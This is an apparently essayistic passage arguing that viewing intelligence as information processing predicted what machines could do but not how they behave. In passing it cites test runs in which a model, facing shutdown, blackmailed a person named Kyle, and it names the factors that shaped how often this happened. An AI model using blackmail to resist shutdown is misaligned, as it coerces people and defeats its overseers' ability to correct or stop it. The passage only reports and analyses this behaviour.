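The premise that intelligence is information processing helped predict what machines would be able to do. It gave Turing, and later Harris, a reason to expect machines that could solve problems like these, when others thought such machines impossible. It didn't help predict how the machines would behave, because it was equally true of the runs in which a model blackmailed Kyle and the runs in which it didn't. How often models misbehaved depended on the goal in the instructions, the wording about shutdown, the training and the surrounding software. A forecaster who knew those things would have done better than one who knew only that the machines process information.
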